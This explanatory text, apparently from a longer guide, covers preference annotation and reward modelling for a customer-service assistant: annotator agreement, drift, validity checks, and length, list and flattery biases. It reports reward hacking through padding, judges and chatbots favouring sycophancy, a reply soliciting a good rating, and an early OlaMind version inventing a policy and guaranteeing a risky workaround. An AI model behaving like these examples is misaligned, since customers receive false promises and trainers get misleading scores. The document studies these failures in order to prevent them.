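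A pilot might reveal problems even in this careful guideline. The section on length allows annotators to break ties by length without specifying whether to prefer the shorter or longer response. The instruction to slightly prefer the shorter one appears in a later section, so someone who remembered only the section on length could choose the longer response and believe they had followed the rules. The grades also overlap, since a one-point difference in helpfulness fits both "slightly better" and "better", and a two-point difference fits both "better" and "much better".

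Using different contractors for different kinds of questions may have affected the labels. Annotators from the contractor assigned general, science and code questions tended to rate one response "better" than the other, while those from the contractor assigned questions in other languages tended to rate the two responses as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the questions in other languages were easier. A team with two contractors can find out which explanation applies by having both label the same 50 pairs.

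HelpSteer3-Preference reports very high agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but the team calculated it after the same filtering that had raised the figure for HelpSteer2-Preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports agreement on all 5,651 of its pairs, each judged by three experts. Kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. The two projects used different kinds of kappa and different material, but filtering probably explains much of the gap.

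Filtering can make sense for training data, but in a pilot it would remove the pairs the supervisor needs to read. A shop should calculate agreement on every pair before filtering, and shouldn't be discouraged if its 0.6 looks poor beside a published 0.89.

### Adjudication

Once the main work begins, someone has to decide which label to keep when two annotators disagree. Chebrolu and colleagues used the rating that at least two of their three annotators gave, or the middle rating if all three differed. Voting works well for slips, because two people are unlikely to misread the same sentence, but it works badly when the guideline is ambiguous. If half the annotators would choose reply A and half reply B, a third vote depends only on which annotator is assigned to cast it.

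For preference pairs, it is better for an adjudicator who knows the guideline well to choose the label and note which guideline sentence decided it. If no sentence decides a pair, the guideline may need a new rule. The adjudicator shouldn't see who gave which label, or they will side with trusted annotators too often.

The team should keep each annotator's original labels, because agreement can't be calculated from the single label that each pair has after adjudication. *EvidenceOutcomes* calculated agreement before its annotators reached a consensus.

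### Repeated pairs

A team can check whether its annotators are consistent by showing them some pairs twice. Participants in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* couldn't see their earlier choices.

| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

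Slight preferences may plausibly be less stable, but the test was too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −7 to 37 points. Participants could also answer "about the same", so moving from "slightly better" to a tie presumably counted as a change, although it is a much smaller change than switching sides.

The participants had no rules to follow and chose the answers they would rather receive to their own questions. Annotators with a written tradeoff rule should repeat their labels more than 68% of the time, though the study didn't test this. If a shop's annotators do no better, they may not be using the rule.

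Repeating pairs also helps the supervisor find the cause of a low kappa. Suppose Maya and Tom each see 20 pilot pairs again after a week, and each makes the same choice on 18. If they shared a standard, they would also agree with each other about 90% of the time. Since they agreed on only 65%, most of their disagreement would have to come from different standards, and a clearer rule should help. If each repeated only 13 of the 20 choices, their own inconsistency alone could explain the disagreement, and the supervisor would do better to allow more ties or shorten the shifts.

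### Checks for drift

Annotators can slowly change how they apply a rule, perhaps because they grow tired of apologies or stop rereading the guideline. Chebrolu and colleagues checked for this by calculating kappa over overlapping groups of 50 items as the empathy ratings progressed. Kappa was steady for nine of the ten questions, but it fluctuated for the question of whether a reply contradicted itself, at times falling below 0.40.

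A shop can make the same calculation, but kappa varies widely in small groups. If the true kappa is 0.68, a group of 50 pairs will often give a value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. One low kappa is a reason to read the recent disagreements, and several in a row are a reason to stop and retrain.

Kappa won't reveal drift if all the annotators drift in the same way. If they all start ignoring the acknowledgement test, for example, they will still agree. Reference items reveal this kind of drift because their answers don't change when the annotators drift. A supervisor can mix about five unmarked reference items into every hundred pairs and replace them from time to time so that nobody memorizes them. When the shop changes its refund policy, someone has to update the reference answers. Otherwise, annotators who have read the new policy will appear to be making mistakes.

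### High agreement on the wrong answer

A guideline can produce nearly perfect agreement and still be bad. If the only rule were "choose the reply with fewer words", Maya and Tom would rarely disagree. They would also choose reply C over reply B every time, and the assistant would learn not to mention refunds. Agreement shows that annotators apply the same standard, but separate evidence is needed to show that the standard is valid, meaning that it measures good service.

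Kraus and Kroll repeat a warning from research on television. A team at UCLA sorted programmes into categories of violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* together with the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. The rules had apparently become so mechanical that they no longer captured what people mean by violence.

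Kraus and Kroll conclude that guidelines for subjective tasks shouldn't try to define every concept fully, and should leave room for what people already understand. The shop's list of permitted remedies can still be exact. But if the guideline defined a fitting acknowledgement as "contains the word sorry", a reply with a stock phrase could pass while one with a kind sentence about the birthday failed. It is better to give examples of fitting acknowledgements and accept a few disagreements about them.

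Nakamura and colleagues warn about a similar shortcut, in which a team forces unclear cases into one category. For example, the rule "When in doubt, choose the shorter reply" would raise agreement, but it would also record a preference for brevity in exactly the pairs where annotators weren't sure the shorter reply was better.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used a method close to the pilot described above, with five language models as the annotators. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also edited the rubrics, which were divided into small criteria. After reading the annotators' reasons, it rewrote the criteria they had disagreed about most and, for comparison, rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. The annotators scored news summaries, medical conversations and chats, all of which already had human ratings.

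On the news summaries, alpha among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65 when the model rewrote the most disputed criteria. Rewriting the other criteria made almost no difference, so disagreement helped identify which criteria needed clearer wording. But the judges came no closer to the human experts. Their correlation with the experts' ratings changed by −0.007, with an uncertainty range of −0.037 to 0.021. By the standard Han and Kim had set in advance, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with people improved for the medical conversations or the chats.

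A likely explanation is that the model doing the rewriting never saw the human ratings. It could make a disputed criterion clearer only by choosing one interpretation, and it had no data on whether the experts shared that interpretation. The shop's supervisor is in a better position because the company can set its own standard. But the supervisor can still be wrong about what helps customers. If most customers would have preferred reply A to reply B, the revised rule has led Maya and Tom to agree on the wrong reply.

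Clarifying a guideline doesn't necessarily move annotators away from the right answer. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the three annotators disagreed with the original study's labels no more than they disagreed with one another under both versions of the guideline. The researchers could check this because they had labels from outside the group. A shop has to collect its equivalent of those labels from customers and past cases.

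### Asking customers

Kraus and Kroll describe a check of this kind at a technology company. Two filters meant to keep controversial questions from reaching an AI assistant agreed little beyond chance (kappa = 0.09). The researchers took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked and asked 80 people who resembled the assistant's users whether each one called for a subjective or value-based answer. The participants often disagreed (alpha = 0.21). But about 16 people judged each question, and the averages leaned clearly towards yes, so the researchers favoured the stricter filter.

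A shop can show recent customers a complaint and two replies, and ask which they would rather have received. Customers need to know which remedies the policy allows, or they won't notice that reply C leaves one out. The shop should also exclude replies that are false or promise too much, because many customers would choose a reply that offers both a refund and a replacement, and that wouldn't be a reason to change the rule.

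For each type of conflict, the shop then compares the reply that most customers chose with the reply that wins under the guideline. If the two match in 60 of 100 pairs, the true match rate could be from about 50% to 70%, which is weak support for the guideline. If they match when information is missing but not when warmth conflicts with brevity, the completeness test can stay and the acknowledgement test needs revising. Agreement among the annotators is irrelevant here, because even a kappa of 0.9 would only mean that they had applied a questionable rule consistently.

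### Checking against resolved cases

Customers reading someone else's complaint may misjudge what they would need in that situation. Records of past cases show what happened to customers who were in it. The shop can choose closed cases with similar problems, hide everything after the assistant's first reply, and have annotators apply the tests for truth and completeness to that reply. It can then compare their judgments with the rest of each record.

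Suppose annotators agree that a set of replies about lost parcels is complete, but many of the customers wrote back to ask how long the refund would take. The guideline's list of required information is then missing an item. If customers who received replies marked incomplete never needed the missing information, the list may be too long.

When reading the records, the shop should check deliveries and payments, because a customer who stops writing may have received the parcel or may have given up. Comparing lost parcels with questions about opening hours would also mislead, because simple questions get resolved whatever the reply is like. Each customer received only one reply, so a past case can show that a reply failed but not that another would have succeeded. To choose between replies such as A and B, which are both complete, the shop needs the randomised comparison of live replies described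 earlier.

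## What the labels teach the model

A reward model never receives the guideline, so it can learn to reward any trait that winning replies tend to share, whether or not annotators were looking for it.

Under the one-page rules, reply B beats reply A because it acknowledges the birthday. But reply B is also more than four times as long and, unlike reply A, it apologises, so the label is equally consistent with a preference for acknowledgement, length or apology. Suppose the acknowledgement test decides 1,000 of the shop's pairs, and the reply that acknowledges the customer's loss is also the longer one in 900 of them. A reward model that measured only length would predict those 900 labels correctly and fail on just the other 100.

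Reinforcement learning can then spread the mistake to customers whose messages no annotator has read. Suppose each extra word adds 0.01 to a reply's score. Reply B's 78 words of sympathy then add 0.78, which gives it a 69% chance of being preferred to the same reply without them, according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Training makes longer replies more common for everyone, including a customer who only asked about opening hours. Researchers call this reward hacking because the assistant exploits a flaw in the reward model to get higher scores without giving better answers.

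A rule that caps sympathy at one sentence keeps the reward model from learning to prefer length only if a short acknowledgement beats a long one in some of the labelled pairs. If every pair sets a long, warm reply against a short, cold one, the model can still learn that preference even when annotators follow the rule perfectly.

### Length, lists and flattery

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly models favour five features of a response: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The two rewrites formed a pair, so both answers had been rewritten by GPT-4o and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those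 of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

The reward models scored the answer with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Lists caused little of this disagreement because people liked them too. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than half of cases.

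In the sycophancy results, the language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people and the reward models chose it about 50% of the time. A company that uses a language model as its annotator therefore has more reason to check whether its labels favor flattery.

Part of the problem seems to start in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs used to train the reward models, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A small preference in the labels may therefore become much stronger in the model. The questions were single messages in English and none was a complaint, so the percentages may differ for customer service.

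Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of their test pairs. A model that always chose the longer response would therefore get 58% right without judging quality at all. They also found that reward scores rose steeply with length among short responses, then levelled off, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. Most service replies are short, so they probably fall in the steep range, where an extra sentence of sympathy would raise the score most.

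Some biases come from people's preferences. A 2026 study in *Science* found that chatbots giving personal advice affirmed users' behaviour even when it was harmful or illegal (Stanford University, 2026). Users became more convinced they were right, and still preferred the agreeable chatbots. A customer who wrongly believes the warranty covers a dropped phone may likewise prefer a reply that agrees. If the shop used customers' votes directly as labels, it could teach the assistant to agree with them, which is another reason to apply the test for truth and policy first.

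### Pairs that separate length from content

The most direct remedy is to add pairs in which the two explanations predict different winners. The shop could write pairs like these:

| Pair | What differs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reply B, and a short version with both remedies and one sentence about the birthday | Length | The short version |
| Reply A, and a reply of the same length that offers only a replacement | Content | Reply A |
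| Reply A with a sentence about the birthday, and reply A with an equally long "thank you for contacting us" | Content | The reply that mentions the birthday |

The first pair teaches the reward model that extra sympathy does not raise a reply's score. The third pair rules out length as the reason the reply with the acknowledgment won.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) automated this approach in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variation. One changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. The other kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details.

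They used the first kind to look for length bias. If a reward model prefers a long response, but changes its choice in more than half the comparisons when only length varies, its original preference probably depended on length. The choice changed that often for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47.43%. The sample included only pairs in which the winning response was longer, so the share among all pairs would probably be lower.

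For each affected pair, the researchers matched the lengths and used the reversed choice as the new label. They also added pairs of equally long responses in which one was better than the other. Then they retrained the reward model and used it to train an assistant.

| | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when people preferred a much shorter response | 24.9% | 49.3% |
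| RewardBench score | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Assistant's win rate against Llama 2 | 28.45% | 32.55% |

The assistant's responses also became about 45% shorter without losing quality, at least according to the model that judged the contest.

The improvement in the first row is less impressive than it looks. When people had preferred the shorter response, the original reward model chose the longer one about three-quarters of the time. After retraining, it chose correctly about half the time. The new pairs removed most of the bias but didn't teach the model to recognise a good short answer. These were also small, weak reward models, with RewardBench scores close to chance. Retraining that changed only a small part of the model left the figure in the first row at 24.8%.

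The new labels in the relabelling came from a reward model's reversed choice, and no person checked that the newly preferred response was better. A shop can avoid this weakness by having its annotators label a few hundred such pairs according to the guideline.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar remedy for all five features. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response, and left the preference label unchanged. Retraining on these pairs reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

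Disagreement rose for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less, so training them further against either feature was a mistake. This is hard to avoid with a design in which the feature appears only in losing responses. A shop that added apologies only to losing replies could teach its assistant never to apologise. The shop should first check whether the model has a bias to correct, and include pairs in which an apology is appropriate.

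Zhao and colleagues kept the same pairs but changed the training method. They first trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small second model to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they trained the reward model to match the human labels while making its scores as unrelated as possible to those predictions. Accuracy rose on pairs where the shorter response won, fell on pairs where the longer one won, and fell slightly overall. They argue that the overall loss comes from no longer using length as a shortcut. That is plausible, but some of the longer winners may have deserved to win because they contained more information.

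### When the right length depends on the question

Some replies, such as step-by-step instructions for a return, have to be long. A correction that treats length the same way for every question can make these replies too short.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model that adjusts for this. It gives each response one score for quality and another for length, and uses the question to decide how much the length score counts:

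total score = quality score + g × length score, where g depends only on the question.

Training pushes the length score to track word count and the quality score to be unrelated to word count. The model learns g from the preference pairs, so nobody has to label questions as needing long or short answers.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary reward model and two methods that reduce length bias uniformly. One balances the training data, and the other, ODIN, separates length from quality but then ignores length. The last two columns show how often each model chose wrongly on two groups of pairs.

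| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when length shouldn't matter | Errors when length should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Depends on the question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The uniform methods corrected one kind of error by causing another, and their overall accuracy fell. The adaptive model did better overall than the ordinary model, but only by one percentage point. The last two columns also call for caution, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the winner was longer or shorter than the loser, without independently establishing which questions needed long answers.

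The assistants trained on these scores differed more. Average reply length was 261 with the ordinary reward model, 125 with balanced data, 206 with ODIN and 228 with the adaptive model. GPT-4o judged the adaptive assistant better than the ordinary one in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with ties in the rest. The assistant trained on balanced data, which gave the shortest replies, did worst, winning 25% and losing 45%.

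A shop can use this approach only if its labels contain the pattern. Annotators need to compare pairs of responses to both upset and calm customers, and to both simple and complicated requests. If the data came only from complaints, the reward model would have no examples of a customer who wants just the answer.

### ByteDance's separate rewards

Another way to control length is to give it a score of its own. Gao and colleagues did this for OlaMind, the ByteDance assistant, which they trained with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage rewarded dialogue quality, policy compliance, correct use of software tools, and a rubric written for each question. The second stage added the other rewards in this table:

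| Reward | Weight | Score before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Policy compliance | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Tool use | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Rubric for the question | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No prohibited terms or other explicit violations | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| No serious business risk, such as promising too much | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Correct format | 0.2 | 0 or 1 |
| Length | 1 | −1 to 0 |
| Hallucination (made-up or unsupported content) | 3 | −1 or 0 |

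The system adds the weighted scores, so it has the weaknesses of any weighted sum. But the weights keep charm from outweighing accuracy. A hallucination lowers the total by 3 points, while perfect scores for dialogue quality and the rubric together add only 2. The weights guard less against promises beyond policy, because the risk reward is worth at most 1 point, though such a promise should also lower the policy score.

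The length penalty uses a reference length and a margin:

- At or below the reference length, the penalty is 0.
- Within the margin above it, the penalty is −(length − reference) / margin.
- Beyond the margin, the penalty stays at −1.

Suppose the reference length is 60 words and the margin is 30. A reply of 75 words gets −(75 − 60) / 30 = −0.5. Replies A and C get no penalty, and reply B, at 109 words, gets the full −1. A 300-word reply also gets −1, so the penalty gives the assistant no reason to cut a reply from 300 words to 109.

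The formula also limits how many extra words an expression of sympathy can justify. If the five levels of dialogue quality are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, a one-level improvement adds 0.25, which offsets the penalty for only 7.5 words above the reference length. Below the reference length, an acknowledgement carries no penalty, so the formula doesn't push the assistant towards curtness. The reference length therefore determines how much room the assistant has for sympathy, and a shop could set it higher for return instructions than for opening hours.

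To check the judge model, Gao and colleagues had experts score 200 sampled cases. The rank correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.870 for dialogue quality, 0.892 for policy compliance and 0.914 for tool use. On 5,000 cases labelled by people, the automatic safety checks were right about business risk 91.7% of the time and about hallucinations 82.6% of the time. These are good results, but dialogue quality combines empathy with six other qualities, so 0.870 doesn't show how well the judge recognises empathy. The largest penalty also depends on the hallucination check, which is the less accurate of the two.

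The researchers then removed one reward at a time and compared the results on OLABENCH, their own benchmark. Without the rubric, the overall score fell from 83.64 to 81.88 out of 100. Policy compliance fell from 4.19 to 4.10 on a five-point scale, and tool use from 4.11 to 3.90. Without the risk reward, the share of replies with a serious business risk rose from 8.7% to 16.2%.

The rubric's effect is modest, perhaps because it overlaps with the other rewards. The benchmark uses much the same criteria as the training, and the same company model judges dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use in both, so an assistant that had learned to produce what that model rates highly would score well. The researchers didn't report testing the effect of removing the length penalty. Average reply length rose from 164 to 212 in the first stage, which had no length penalty, and fell to 156 after the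 second. Rewards for quality may encourage longer replies, but other parts of the training also changed between the stages.

The live tests are better evidence that the whole system works. In the community-support test of 14,100 sessions, Gao and colleagues randomly assigned users to OlaMind or the existing system. Resolutions were 28.92% higher with OlaMind, and transfers to staff were 6.08% lower.

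This test compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the rubric's effect. An early version of OlaMind, trained on examples but without the reinforcement learning that uses the rubric, had already raised resolutions by 11.79% and reduced transfers by 2.55% in a smaller trial. To measure the rubric's contribution, ByteDance would have to compare the full assistant with one trained without the rubric, on similar customers in the same weeks.

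### Does training for warmth reduce accuracy?

If warmth itself made models less accurate, even a careful acknowledgement rule could lead to more false statements. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

The dispute began with a July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the following April. It reports an experiment that used 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer while preserving every fact and adding little length. They trained five models to imitate the warmer replies, then tested them on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

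The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion. A customer might write, for example, "I'm so upset, and I know I'm entitled to a refund and a replacement."

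Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

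In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that a control was missing. Training on any new set of conversations can make a model worse at other tasks, so they also trained models on the original replies, with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on versions of the four tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

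| Test | Llama: original tone / warm | Qwen: original tone / warm | DeepSeek: original tone / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Most scores fell even without added warmth. Across the 12 comparisons, the warm models scored on average about 2 points higher than the models trained on the original replies. Warmth clearly lowered scores further only in general knowledge, for two of the three models.

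This is strong evidence that warmth doesn't cause every drop in accuracy after such training, but it doesn't overturn the earlier study. In that study, training on cold replies from the same conversations did little harm, which is hard to explain if the conversations alone lowered accuracy. Perhaps direct, concise replies happen to suit factual tests. The later study also used nearly ten times as many conversations, smaller models on the whole, and more multiple-choice questions, which leave a model less room to soften an answer. Its test with emotional messages added a sentence expressing emotion but no mistaken belief, so it didn't repeat the condition in which the earlier study found the largest gap.

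Some of the later study's own results also suggest that training for warmth or empathy can lower a model's honesty score. Shi and colleagues trained the same models on 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. All three models scored lower on honesty with the uniformly warm tone, by 15, 29 and 7 percentage points. In a single preliminary run, they also used reinforcement learning with a reward that mainly measured empathy. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while general knowledge and honesty each fell by about 6 points.

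That last experiment is the closest to a shop that rewards warmth too heavily. The others trained models to imitate replies rather than to learn from preference labels. Together, the two studies support using warmth where the customer's message calls for it, and having a separate reward or gate for truth.

OlaMind's results suggest that such a combination can work. Learning from expert-style examples raised the company model's dialogue quality from 3.28 to 3.81, but its hallucination rate on the benchmark also rose, from 23.7% to 43.9%. Either study's findings could explain that rise. After the second stage of reinforcement learning, which heavily penalized hallucinations, dialogue quality was 4.03 and the hallucination rate was 19.7%, lower than before training.

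### Signs of a badly taught assistant

A shop can find bad habits early by giving the assistant the same few hundred customer messages before and after each round of training. Annotators can then compare the two sets of replies and look for four signs.

| Sign | What to count | Likely fault in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sympathy | Acknowledgements that would fit any complaint, and phrases that recur across replies | Annotators gave credit for any kind sentence |
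| Padding | Words the customer wouldn't miss | The acknowledging reply was nearly always the longer one |
| Curt replies to upset customers | Replies that ignore a stated feeling or loss | Too few upset customers in the data, or a uniform correction for length |
| Promises beyond policy | Dates, payments and exceptions that the policy or order record doesn't support | Annotators chose kind replies without the policy on screen |

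Stock sympathy can be mistaken for empathy. Gao and colleagues describe an early version of OlaMind as showing reassurance and empathy, and give "dear", "hello~" and "don't worry" as examples. These phrases could appear in a reply to almost any complaint. An automated judge that counts friendly phrases will score such replies highly, so a person should read a sample.

The shop should check for padding by comparing the length of replies with their content. If replies grow from 50 to 70 words and offer no more remedies or instructions, the extra words are probably padding. Some padding may raise the assistant's scores. One sample reply in ByteDance's material answers a question about ID cards, then asks the customer for a good rating.

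An overall average can hide curt replies to upset customers. Suppose one customer in ten is upset, and the share of those customers who get an acknowledgement falls from 90% to 50%. Across all replies, the share with an acknowledgement falls by only 4 percentage points. The shop should report results for upset customers separately, especially after adding a length penalty.

Promises beyond policy are rarer and do more harm. ByteDance's staff check live conversations every day and found serious business risks in fewer than 0.05% of them. At that rate, a random sample of 200 replies would contain none about 90% of the time. A better test uses messages that invite a promise, such as "The last agent told me I could have both" or "Can you guarantee it will be here by Saturday?" In one of ByteDance's test cases, a user asked about a section of the app that had disappeared. The first-stage version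 of OlaMind invented a "system policy" to explain it and guaranteed that a risky workaround would work.
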